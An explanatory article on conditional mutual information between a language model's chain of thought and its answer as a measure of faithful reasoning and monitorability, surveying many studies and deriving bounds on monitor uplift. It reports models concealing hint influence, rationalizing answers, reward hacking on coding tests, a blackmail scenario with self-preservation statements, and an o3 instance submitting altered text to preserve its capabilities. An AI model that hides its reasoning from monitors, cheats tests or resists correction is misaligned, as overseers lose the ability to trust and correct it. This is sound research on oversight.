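# Conditional mutual information between a model's chain of thought and its answer as a measure of faithful reasoning

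## What the quantity is and what it is meant to settle

Conditional mutual information, I(O;Z|X), is a proposed measure of how closely a language model's written reasoning is connected to its final answer. X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning, called the chain of thought or the trace, and O is the final answer. The quantity is the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer when someone who already has the prompt reads the trace.

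Interest in this quantity comes from oversight. Developers have people or other models read traces to try to catch a model that is gaming its tests or following a hint it should have ignored. This is worth doing only if the trace is related to the answer. A fluent trace seems to be, and I(O;Z|X) is an attempt to measure how closely the two are related.

### How a model gets from prompt to answer

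A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A reasoning model first writes a trace this way, until it produces a marker that closes the reasoning. It then carries on in the same manner to write the final answer, which can be anything from a single letter to a whole program. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, write the probability of getting a particular trace z and a particular answer o from a prompt x as a product:

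p(z,o|x) = p(z|x) · p(o|x,z)

Because the draws are random, the same prompt yields different traces and sometimes different answers. Weighting each possible trace by how likely the model is to write it, and adding up, gives the marginal answer distribution:

p(o|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(o|x,z)

This is how often each answer appears when one runs the prompt many times and lets the model reason normally. Zhou and colleagues distinguish it from the probabilities the model assigns to answers when it does not reason, which can be quite different.

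The prompt appears alongside the trace in the last factor, p(o|x,z), because the model still has access to the whole prompt when it writes its answer. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) draw this as a graph with arrows from the prompt to the trace and from both the prompt and the trace to the answer. Information can therefore reach the answer through the trace or directly from the prompt, and the text alone does not show which happened. Ordinary training does little to favor the route through the trace. For example, the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded correct answers and proper formatting without directly considering the content of the trace, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) recounts.

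*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, collects cases in which a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. In one, experimenters gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation of several steps that ended in 4, inventing some of the arithmetic to get there. An analysis of the model's internals found that those steps had little effect on the answer, which came from the hint. A reader of the trace would have seen no sign of the hint's influence. In tests of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

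In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on a model's internal activations to predict whether the model was about to use a tool. The probe could sometimes do this before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers perturbed the activations along the direction that encoded the decision, behavior flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often rationalized the new choice.

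The same model can work through one question in its trace and merely perform reasoning on another, and both traces will read like reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how early the final answer could be named by probes of this general sort and by a second model that only read the trace. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly call for recall, the probes could name the answer much earlier than the second model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two improved at more similar rates as the trace went on. The average gap between their rates of improvement in DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker in GPT-OSS 120B (0.435 against 0.227), so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

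### Four properties that share a name

A chain of thought is faithful if it represents what actually led the model to its answer. Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so researchers test related properties instead and tend to call those faithfulness too. They have used at least four properties this way, either under that name or as proxies for it.

One is the answer's dependence on the trace, which researchers test by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer when they replace the reasoning with an ellipsis, that answer did not depend much on the reasoning.

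Another is disclosure, meaning that the trace mentions what influenced the answer. The hint experiments test for this by adding a hint to the prompt, picking out the cases where it changed the answer, and checking whether the trace mentions it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) sorts earlier tests of whole traces by much the same division between dependence and disclosure.

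A trace can also be sufficient, meaning that someone who reads it can predict the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) make sufficiency one of three requirements for faithfulness, along with versions of dependence and disclosure, and point out that a trace can meet one requirement and fail another. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a more demanding test of prediction, measuring whether a trace written for one question helps an observer predict the model's answer to an altered version of that question.

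The last property is monitorability. A monitor is a model or person that reads the prompt and trace to detect some attribute of the answer, written Y here, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the trace, since a weak monitor can miss attributes that a strong one would detect.

These properties do not always occur together in practice. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran hint experiments on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces failed the disclosure test in every setting. They then replaced each failing trace with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. So a fair number of traces that did not disclose the hint still contributed to the answer, and whether they count as faithful depends on which property is meant.

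Even disclosure is hard to measure. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three detectors on 10,276 traces from cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. A list of text patterns found the hint acknowledged in 74.4% of traces, the same list backed by a panel of language models in 82.6%, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, in 69.7%. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please, the panel's figure was 97.3% and the judge's was 53.9%. The detectors usually gave the same result on whether the hint was in the text, but differed on whether a passing mention was enough or the trace had to present the hint as a reason. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first of twelve by one method and seventh by another, which is a good reason not to compare faithfulness percentages from different papers.

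Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examine the gap between faithfulness and monitorability in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They had DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in code and found an internal direction associated with one of its stated reasoning steps, identifying a vulnerability. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is evidence, of borderline statistical significance, that the step played some part in the computation. A jury of three language models was then given the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer, and graded the analyses. The jury's grade was exactly right 42% of the time, whereas giving every analysis the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time.

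In one of its mistakes, the jury unanimously accepted the model's report that null characters hidden in a string would cause a buffer overflow. The report was wrong, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury had all the information it needed to catch the error. Grading security analyses is harder than what most monitors do, so the result is weak evidence about monitors in general, but it does show that a monitor can fail to use information it has.

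Of the four properties, I(O;Z|X) is closest to sufficiency, because it measures how much the trace helps predict the answer once the prompt is known. Most of the disagreement is over how much it also reveals about dependence, disclosure and monitorability.

### The definitions

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For the answers to a single prompt x it is

H(O|X=x) = −Σ_o p(o|x) log p(o|x)

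The term −log p(o|x) is larger for rarer answers, and one can think of it as the surprise at seeing that answer. Entropy is the average surprise. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer and highest if all possible answers are equally common. Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.

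Averaging over prompts gives the conditional entropy H(O|X), which is how much the answer varies across repeated samples from the same prompt. H(O|X,Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has read the trace as well, averaged over prompts and traces. Conditional mutual information is the difference:

I(O;Z|X) = H(O|X) − H(O|X,Z)

I(O;Z|X) conditions on the prompt X so that it measures only the information the trace adds about the answer beyond what the prompt provides. Without this conditioning, a trace that merely copied the question would look informative, because across a set of different questions, the question itself strongly predicts the answer.

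Both entropies are averages of surprise over the same samples, so one can subtract sample by sample. For one prompt x, one trace z and the answer o that followed, the score is

log p(o|x,z) − log p(o|x)

The score compares the answer's probability after a particular trace with its probability averaged over all the traces the model might have written. The score's average over many samples is I(O;Z|X). Anwar and colleagues use an estimate of this average as a reward in training.

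There is a third way to write the same quantity, which needs one more definition. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_o P(o) log [P(o) / Q(o)]

It is the average extra surprise for someone who expects Q when the outcomes really follow P. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes the result. Now hold one prompt and one trace fixed, and average the score over the answers that might follow. The result is the KL divergence from the marginal answer distribution to the distribution of answers after that trace. Averaging again, over traces and prompts, gives

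I(O;Z|X) = average over x and z of D( p(O|x,z) ‖ p(O|x) )

I(O;Z|X) measures how far, on average, a trace shifts the probabilities of the answers from their values across all traces for the same prompt. The size of this shift is never negative, so its average isn't either. The score for a single sample, however, is negative whenever the model gives an answer that its trace made less likely.

### A worked example

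Suppose a model faces a multiple-choice question and, over many runs, answers A in 60% of samples and B in 40%. The entropy of its answer is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits

or 0.673 nats. Before reading any trace, this is how uncertain an observer is who knows the prompt and knows the model's habits.

Suppose first that some traces always lead to A and the rest always lead to B. The trace then determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(O|X,Z) is zero and I(O;Z|X) is the full 0.971 bits. Each sample that answers A scores log₂(1/0.6) = 0.737 bits and each that answers B scores log₂(1/0.4) = 1.322 bits, and the weighted average is again 0.971. B scores higher because it is less likely given X alone.

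Now suppose the trace is irrelevant to the answer. Whatever the model writes in it, the model then answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Reading the trace doesn't help an observer predict the answer. Every sample scores log₂ 1 = 0, so I(O;Z|X) is 0.

Most real traces presumably fall somewhere between. Say that 62.5% of the traces lean towards A and the other 37.5% lean towards B, and that the model follows the lean 90% of the time. Answer A then turns up in 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 60% of samples, as before. After reading either kind of trace, the observer faces a 90/10 split, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. So

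I(O;Z|X) = 0.971 − 0.469 = 0.502 bits

and the trace removes a little over half of the uncertainty. The single-sample scores behind that average look like this:

| Trace leans towards | Answer given | Share of samples | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 56.25% | +0.585 |
| A | B | 6.25% | −2.000 |
| B | B | 33.75% | +1.170 |
| B | A | 3.75% | −2.585 |

The score is negative in the one sample in ten where the model's answer goes against its reasoning. These negative scores are large, but rare enough that the average stays positive. The KL form gives the same average. A trace that favours A diverges from the 60/40 distribution by 0.326 bits, and one that favours B diverges by 0.794 bits. Weighting these by how often each kind of trace occurs gives 0.625 × 0.326 + 0.375 × 0.794 = 0.502 bits.

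These sums depend only on probabilities, not on what the trace means. A model that wrote "heron" before every A and "gravel" before every B, with no other reasoning, would get the same 0.971 bits as a model whose careful arguments always determined its answer.

The example also shows a limit. The remaining uncertainty H(O|X,Z) cannot fall below zero, so

I(O;Z|X) ≤ H(O|X)

For the 60/40 prompt, no trace can bring the average above 0.971 bits. The maximum would be 0.081 bits if the model answered A in 99% of samples, and zero if it always answered A.

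### Three positions

Anwar and colleagues hold that I(O;Z|X) is worth measuring and raising because a trace that carries no information about the answer beyond the prompt cannot help anyone who reads it. Jia and colleagues hold that a faithful trace must do more than predict the answer. They therefore think one must intervene on the trace to see whether the answer changes, and also ask what in the prompt influenced the answer without appearing in the trace. The remaining view, based on the theory of usable information, is that only the information a reader with limited abilities can extract from the trace should count, even if an ideal reader could extract more.

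## The case for it: a trace unrelated to the answer cannot help its reader

Suppose a developer has a monitor read a model's traces to find out whether its programs cheat on their tests. If the model writes the same traces in the same proportions whether or not the program that follows cheats, reading them doesn't help the monitor. Anwar and colleagues generalize this in a theorem about I(O;Z|X). The theorem covers every attribute of the answer, including those nobody has thought to check for, and limits how much a trace can help when it carries some information about the answer.

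*Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It* states that monitoring can succeed only if the trace contains enough information about the attribute and the monitor can extract it. The theorem concerns the first condition and assumes the second.

### What a monitor gains from the trace

In the causal graph that Anwar and colleagues use, the attribute Y depends only on the answer O and perhaps the prompt X. Whether a program hardcodes the outputs its tests expect is such an attribute, because one can determine it by examining the program and the task. The graph doesn't cover whether the model meant to cheat, since the program and the task aren't enough to determine that.

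They compare two ideal monitors, one that sees only the prompt and one that sees the prompt and the trace. Each knows the exact probability of every value of Y given what it sees, and names the likeliest. Write p(y|x,z) for the probability that the attribute has the value y after prompt x and trace z. The monitor that reads the trace is right with probability max_y p(y|x,z), the largest of these probabilities, and the prompt-only monitor with probability max_y p(y|x). The uplift, δ, is the average difference:

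δ = average over x and z of [ max_y p(y|x,z) − max_y p(y|x) ]

In the earlier example, a model answered A in 60% of samples and gave the answer its trace favored in 90%. Let Y be whether the answer is A. The prompt-only monitor always predicts yes and is right 60% of the time. The monitor that reads the trace predicts the answer the trace favors and is right 90% of the time, so the uplift is 0.30. Uplift is never negative, since an ideal monitor can always ignore the trace.

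*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists uplift among four indicators that frontier developers should publish, and reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covers all four.

The ideal prompt-only monitor is hard to beat because it already accounts for how often the model cheats on each prompt. In one set of training runs by Anwar and colleagues, a model ended up cheating on about 96% of coding tasks, and a real monitor that read its traces was right about 92% of the time. Labeling every program a cheat would have been right about 96% of the time, so the uplift could have been at most four points. A developer who didn't yet know that the model cheated would still have learned it from those traces.

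### The bound

The theorem says that

δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

with information in nats. The proof starts with one prompt x and one trace z. Let y* be the likeliest value of the attribute after that trace. The prompt-only monitor's best guess is at least as likely as y*, so

max_y p(y|x,z) − max_y p(y|x) ≤ p(y*|x,z) − p(y*|x)

The right-hand side is the change in a single probability, so it cannot exceed the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities, which is the L1 distance between the two distributions.

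Next comes Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates L1 distance to KL divergence. For any distributions P and Q,

L1 distance ≤ √(2 D(P‖Q))

Here P is the distribution of Y after the trace, and Q is its distribution given only the prompt. Averaging over prompts and traces shows that δ is at most the average of √(2D). The square root is concave, so by Jensen's inequality this average is at most the square root of twice the average divergence. The average divergence is I(Y;Z|X), by the KL form given earlier with Y in place of O, so δ ≤ √(2I(Y;Z|X)).

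The step that uses the L1 distance is looser than it has to be. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever one value gains the others must lose. If the probability of cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of not cheating falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The L1 distance is 0.2, but neither probability has moved by more than 0.1. In general a single probability changes by at most half the L1 distance. Carrying the half through the remaining steps gives a bound half as large:

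δ ≤ √(I(Y;Z|X) / 2)

Here are both bounds for the examples from the previous section, and for an evenly balanced attribute that each trace makes 60% likely one way or the other:

| Example | Information (nats) | Actual uplift | Original bound | Tightened bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 answer, trace settles it | 0.673 | 0.40 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 60/40 answer, model follows the trace's lean 90% of the time | 0.348 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
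| 60/40 answer, trace irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced attribute, trace shifts it to 60/40 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The original bound is useless in the first row, since no monitor can gain more than 100 percentage points. The tightened bound is nearly exact in the last row (0.1003 against 0.1000), so no smaller constant would work in general.

The last row also shows that the limit falls slowly as information shrinks. A trace that supplies only 0.020 nats can still add ten points to a monitor's accuracy. A low I(Y;Z|X) is therefore weak evidence that traces are useless to an ideal monitor, though a value of zero proves it.

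### From one attribute to the whole answer

The bound concerns information about one attribute, I(Y;Z|X), and a developer may not know which attributes will matter. The link to I(O;Z|X) comes from the chain rule, which lets one count the information in two variables by taking either of them first. Applied to the answer and the attribute together, it gives

I(O,Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

I(O,Y;Z|X) = I(O;Z|X) + I(Y;Z|O,X)

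The last term is zero. Y depends only on the answer and the prompt, so for someone who has both of these the trace adds nothing about Y. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The trace's information about the answer, I(O;Z|X), is the sum of its information about the attribute, I(Y;Z|X), and its information about the rest of the answer. Neither part can be negative, so I(Y;Z|X) is never larger than I(O;Z|X). A positive I(O;Z|X) is therefore necessary for uplift on any attribute defined on the answer.

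Positive mutual information is not sufficient, because the information may all be unrelated to what the reader needs to know. Suppose half of a model's programs use a loop and half use recursion, and within each group half are honest and half cheat. If the trace always states whether the program uses a loop or recursion but gives no clue about cheating, I(O;Z|X) is one bit, but the accuracy of a monitor looking for cheating stays at 50%.

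Uplift can also be zero when the trace carries information about the attribute. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time overall, 2% of the time after half of its traces and 18% after the other half. I(Y;Z|X) is then 0.058 bits, but "honest" is the best guess after every trace, so accuracy is 90% with or without reading. A developer with time to inspect only some of the programs would still want to start with the 18% group, so accuracy is a poor measure for rare misbehavior. Log loss, the average surprise at the true value of Y, is a better one because reading the trace improves the ideal monitor's log loss by exactly I(Y;Z|X).

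Some attributes are harder to monitor than others for reasons largely unrelated to how honestly the model reasons. Anwar and colleagues show that an ideal monitor that reads the answer can beat the ideal trace monitor by at most √(2 I(Y;O|X,Z)). That limit is large only if the trace leaves much of the answer open and the attribute depends on what is left open. For example, a trace may describe a correct recursive algorithm while the program still overflows the memory stack because of a choice the model made only when writing the code. Anwar and colleagues expect attributes of the overall plan to be easier to monitor than such details.

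### How much information a reliable monitor needs

The uplift bound gives the most that a certain amount of information can do. Anwar and colleagues also work in the other direction, from a target accuracy to the least information that could achieve it. They use Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain an outcome can be if someone is able to guess it well. For a yes/no attribute, a monitor that is right a fraction α of the time implies a remaining uncertainty of at most

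h(α) = −α log₂ α − (1−α) log₂ (1−α)

The trace has to remove the rest, so

I(Y;Z|X) ≥ H(Y|X) − h(α)

For an attribute that the prompt leaves evenly balanced, H(Y|X) is one bit. To predict it with 70% accuracy, a monitor needs a trace that carries at least 0.119 bits of information about it. The minimum is 0.531 bits for 90% accuracy and 0.919 for 99%, and each additional point of accuracy raises it by more than the last. A trace that gives weak evidence of what the model will do can therefore support a mediocre monitor, but a reliable one needs a trace that nearly determines the attribute.

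The thresholds depend on how often the model cheats. If it cheats 10% of the time, H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits, and 90% accuracy requires no information, because always guessing "honest" achieves it. Reaching 99% requires 0.388 bits.

Since I(O;Z|X) is at least as large as I(Y;Z|X), each of these figures is also a minimum for I(O;Z|X). Reaching the minimum does not guarantee that a monitor will succeed, because a trace's 0.919 bits about the answer may concern the wrong attribute, and a real monitor may fail to extract them.

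### Why reading a trace is as good as setting it

When a model wrote the whole trace itself, a correlation between the trace and the answer shows that the trace influences the answer, not only that it predicts it. This responds to a common objection to measures of this kind, that correlation doesn't show influence and one has to alter the trace to learn whether it affects the answer. The response follows from how models generate text and is not one of Anwar and colleagues' theorems.

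A trace and an answer can be correlated without either affecting the other if something else, most obviously the prompt, drives both. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this the common-cause structure and infers it for GPT-3.5 Turbo on addition problems. The model's accuracy was 78.2% with its own trace, 76.8% with a correct trace substituted, and 76.4% with the digits in its trace corrupted. Neither change was statistically significant. Keeping the trace but adding a suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt lowered accuracy to 22.8%. Conditioning on the prompt removes the correlation due to the prompt, so I(O;Z|X) is zero in a pure common-cause structure.

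A hidden cause could still vary from run to run while the prompt stays the same. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives a causal model of text generation that makes this easy to check. In it, the sampler draws each token using fresh random noise, and the network has no memory apart from the text so far. The network's internal activations are functions of that text, so anyone with the language model could recompute them.

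Fix the prompt, then. The trace depends on the noise that the sampler drew while writing the trace. The answer depends on the prompt, the text of the trace, and new noise that is independent of the old. Among the runs in which the model happened to write a particular trace z, the new noise has the same distribution as in any other run. Pasting z in after the prompt and letting the model continue would therefore give the same distribution of answers:

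p(o | x, do(z)) = p(o | x, z)

The notation do(z) means that someone inserted the trace z rather than letting the model write it. By the equation, conditioning on a trace and inserting it give the same distribution over answers, so if I(O;Z|X) is positive, some of the traces the model writes lead to different answers because of their text.

This also limits what an early decision inside the model can explain. Before a model had written any reasoning, researchers in the probe experiments described earlier could sometimes predict from its activations whether it would use a tool. With a fixed prompt, those activations are the same in every run, so they may explain why the model usually uses the tool, but not why its choice varies between runs.

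A similar point applies to monitors that read activations. Anwar and colleagues draw a second graph in which activations (L) have a separate path to the answer, and show that an ideal monitor with access to them gains at most √(2 I(Y;L|X,Z)) in accuracy. In an ordinary model, the activations computed from the prompt and trace are functions of that text, so this limit is zero. Real monitors can still do better with activations than with text. A follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), used partial traces to predict whether a 7-billion-parameter model would respond safely to harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. Before any training for monitorability, two language models that read the text reached 60.5% and 63.8% balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe responses equally. A simple classifier trained on activations reached 71.4%. The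 classifier had the advantage of labelled examples, but the text contained the same information as the activations, and the language models failed to use some of it.

### Where the equivalence breaks

The equivalence fails if the reader sees only a summary. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* notes that some providers, including OpenAI, hide the full trace from users. The full trace then causes both the summary and the answer, so the summary may predict the answer well even though rewriting it would not change the answer. A summary written from only the prompt and the trace cannot carry more information about the answer than the trace does. If the summarizer also sees the answer, the summary can carry more, and a score computed from summaries may be higher than one computed from the full traces.

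A sentence within a trace can also predict the answer without affecting it, because earlier sentences influence both. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Some traces included statements about self-preservation, such as that the model's survival came first. The researchers resampled the traces until this content no longer reappeared, and the distribution of final actions hardly changed, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Even if such statements appeared more often before blackmail, that would not show that they caused it.

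The equation also doesn't cover what happens when someone inserts text that the model would be unlikely to write, because I(O;Z|X) averages over the model's own traces. In the same scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces had effects clustered near zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. An experiment with artificial edits can therefore find little effect even when a model's answers depend heavily on what it writes itself.

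Other failures come from unrecorded randomness or inputs. If a service sends the same prompt sometimes to one model and sometimes to another, the choice of model affects both the trace and the answer. A system prompt that varies without the researcher's knowledge also affects both. Latent reasoning, in which a model does some of its thinking in hidden vectors that match no words, need not cause this failure. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a design in which the model computes these vectors deterministically, so they cannot vary between runs with the same preceding text. A design that drew them at random would break the equivalence.

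### What the argument claims about faithfulness

Anwar and colleagues do not claim that I(O;Z|X) measures faithfulness. In the follow-up, they call monitorability "related to, but weaker than, complete faithfulness" and say they study whether the trace retains an accessible signal about what the model will do. They acknowledge that I(O;Z|X) can be positive when the trace is a post-hoc explanation or contains pieces of the answer. They also say it is unclear whether their analysis applies to properties of the model's computation, or of the model itself, such as whether it has detected that it is being tested.

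The quantity doesn't depend on what the words mean, as with "heron" and "gravel", so it can be high even when traces suggest the opposite of what the model does. Their follow-up describes a model that writes honest-looking reasoning before every program that cheats and describes cheating before every honest program. If the two cases are equally common, the trace carries one bit about whether the program cheats. An ideal monitor would learn to expect the opposite of the stated plan, but a person who believed the trace would be wrong every time.

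When a model's reasoning and answer don't match, the value of I(O;Z|X) would depend on how regular the mismatch is. In one example from the follow-up, Claude Opus 4.5 derived a fraction in a competition problem and then wrote 27903 + 32768 = 237. The sum is wrong, but 237 was the correct answer to the problem, and Anthropic says this suggests the model had memorized it. If the model gave 237 whatever it wrote beforehand, I(O;Z|X) for that prompt would be zero, as it should be, because the derivation would have had no effect on the answer. In another case, a version of OpenAI's o3 correctly identified random strings in its reasoning, as its task required, and then submitted different text intended to preserve its capabilities. If it did this predictably, I(O;Z|X) could be high despite the deception.

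They say that I(O;Z|X) must be positive if a model needs its trace to solve a task, but this holds only if the model's answers to a given question vary. Suppose a model cannot multiply two large numbers without written working, but always gets the product right with it. Its answer is the same every time, so H(O|X) is zero and so is I(O;Z|X), even though removing the working would make the answer wrong.

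A trace the model needs to reach its answer may also fail to disclose what influenced that answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had models diagnose difficult medical cases. They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target diagnosis without one. They then compared how often the model reached the diagnosis with and without a particular fact about the patient, and took the excess as a lower bound on that fact's influence. Among correct answers with a necessary trace, the patient's sex had influenced at least 19%, and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The traces almost never acknowledged either influence.

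This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns attributes of the answer and Bürger and colleagues asked what caused the answer. A trace could predict a diagnosis perfectly, and so give I(O;Z|X) its highest possible value, without mentioning that the patient's sex affected the diagnosis.

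## The case for intervening on the trace and asking what it omits

Some researchers think faithfulness is about causes, so they care more about whether the trace omits something like the patient's sex than about how well it predicts the diagnosis. They want to know whether the trace helped produce the answer, and whether anything in the prompt influenced the answer without appearing in the trace. To find out, they change the trace or the prompt and check whether the answer changes.

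The case for intervening on the trace rests mainly on two limits of I(O;Z|X). It can be zero even when the answer depends on the trace, and it isn't designed to detect influences that bypass the trace. The general warning that correlation isn't causation is a weaker reason, because for whole traces that the model wrote itself, a positive I(O;Z|X) already shows that the trace influences the answer.

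### Four ways to alter a trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that later researchers have reused and revised. The team gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences.

The early answering test cuts the trace off after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its eventual answer, the rest of the trace may be a post-hoc explanation. Plotting how often the truncated traces give the original answer produces a curve, and the area over it is zero if truncation never changes the answer. The area was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time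 on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three tasks with the smallest areas.

They also inserted a mistake into one sentence and had the model write the rest of the trace from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the mistake, or it may have noticed it and recovered. The areas ranged from 0.52 on AQuA to 0.07 on ARC Easy, and the tasks ranked in nearly the same order as before.

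A trace might also help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The model could encode information in its choice of words, so Lanham and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the traces without seeing the questions. Accuracy hardly changed on almost all tasks. Alternatively, the trace could help only by giving the network more tokens to compute over. They tested this by replacing the traces with strings of dots, called filler tokens, and found no gain in accuracy.

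The answer's dependence on the trace had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy by only one point, but early answering showed more dependence than on any other task except AQuA. Dependence was more closely related to model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully. But a model that can already answer a question has little need for a trace, so low dependence may only mean that the question was easy for it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to learn how the model reasoned, so they could not tell how much weight each test deserved.

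The result for filler tokens no longer holds for all models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic problems without written reasoning. The models answered either immediately or after the numbers from 1 to 100. The numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on problems with several nested operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Qwen3-235B didn't improve on either task. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) also reports gains in open-weight models. On a two-fact addition task, 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%, and 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's from 21.1% to 24.1%. Filler placed before the question did not help.

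So if deleting a trace makes a model less accurate, part of the loss may come from having fewer tokens rather than from losing the reasoning, which makes filler of the same length a useful second comparison. The result also shows a limit of I(O;Z|X). The counting sequence is identical on every run, so it carries no information about the answer and I(O;Z|X) is zero, but removing it lowers Opus 4.5's multiplication score by ten points.

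### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley wanted a definition of faithfulness that would not require a new test for every task. A prompt can affect an answer directly or through the trace, and they hold that in faithful reasoning the relevant information goes through the trace. They derive three requirements from this.

A trace is sufficient if H(O|Z) is low, which means that someone who reads only the trace can predict the answer. It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing to that prediction:

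I(X;O|Z) = H(O|Z) − H(O|X,Z) ≈ 0

It is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer.

Completeness is measured by I(X;O|Z), the information the prompt adds about the answer for someone who already has the trace, and Jia and colleagues want it to be low. It is easy to confuse with I(O;Z|X), which swaps the prompt and the trace. That quantity measures what the trace adds once the prompt is known, and its advocates want it to be high.

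The two quantities also need different kinds of variation. One can compute I(O;Z|X) for a single prompt if the model's answers vary from run to run. I(X;O|Z) is always zero for a single prompt, because the prompt doesn't vary. It is also zero if every trace repeats its prompt in full. To detect an omission, one needs several prompts that could lead to the same trace, such as one question with different hints.

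### A hint on which the two measures disagree

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Half of the prompts add that a professor favors A, and the other half that a professor favors B. Compare three models:

- The open follower writes that it will go with the professor, names the professor's answer and gives it.
- The silent follower always gives the professor's answer too, but its traces are generic remarks unrelated to the hint.
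- The waverer never mentions the professor. Half of its traces argue for A and half for B, whatever the hint. If the argument and the hint agree, it gives that answer, and if they conflict, it gives each answer half the time.

| Model | I(O;Z\|X), bits | I(X;O\|Z), bits | H(O\|Z), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open follower | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silent follower | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Waverer | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 |

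When the hint favors A, the waverer answers A 75% of the time, so its answer has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The answer is certain if the trace argues for A, while A and B are equally likely if it argues for B, so knowing the trace leaves an average of 0.5 bits. The difference is 0.311 bits. Swapping the roles of hint and argument gives the same figure for I(X;O|Z).

The measures rank the open follower and the waverer in opposite orders. I(O;Z|X) rates the waverer's traces as informative and the open follower's as worthless, whereas I(X;O|Z) rates the open follower's traces as complete and the waverer's as missing something that affects its answers. I(O;Z|X) also gives the open and silent followers the same score, because neither model's answer varies once the prompt is fixed.

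The three requirements that Jia and colleagues describe as logically independent are not quite independent if one computes them from the same probabilities. H(O|Z) is the sum of I(X;O|Z) and H(O|X,Z), and neither term can be negative, so a trace that fully determines the answer is always complete. A complete trace need not determine the answer. If a model answers at random, regardless of prompt and trace, its traces are complete but don't help predict the answer.

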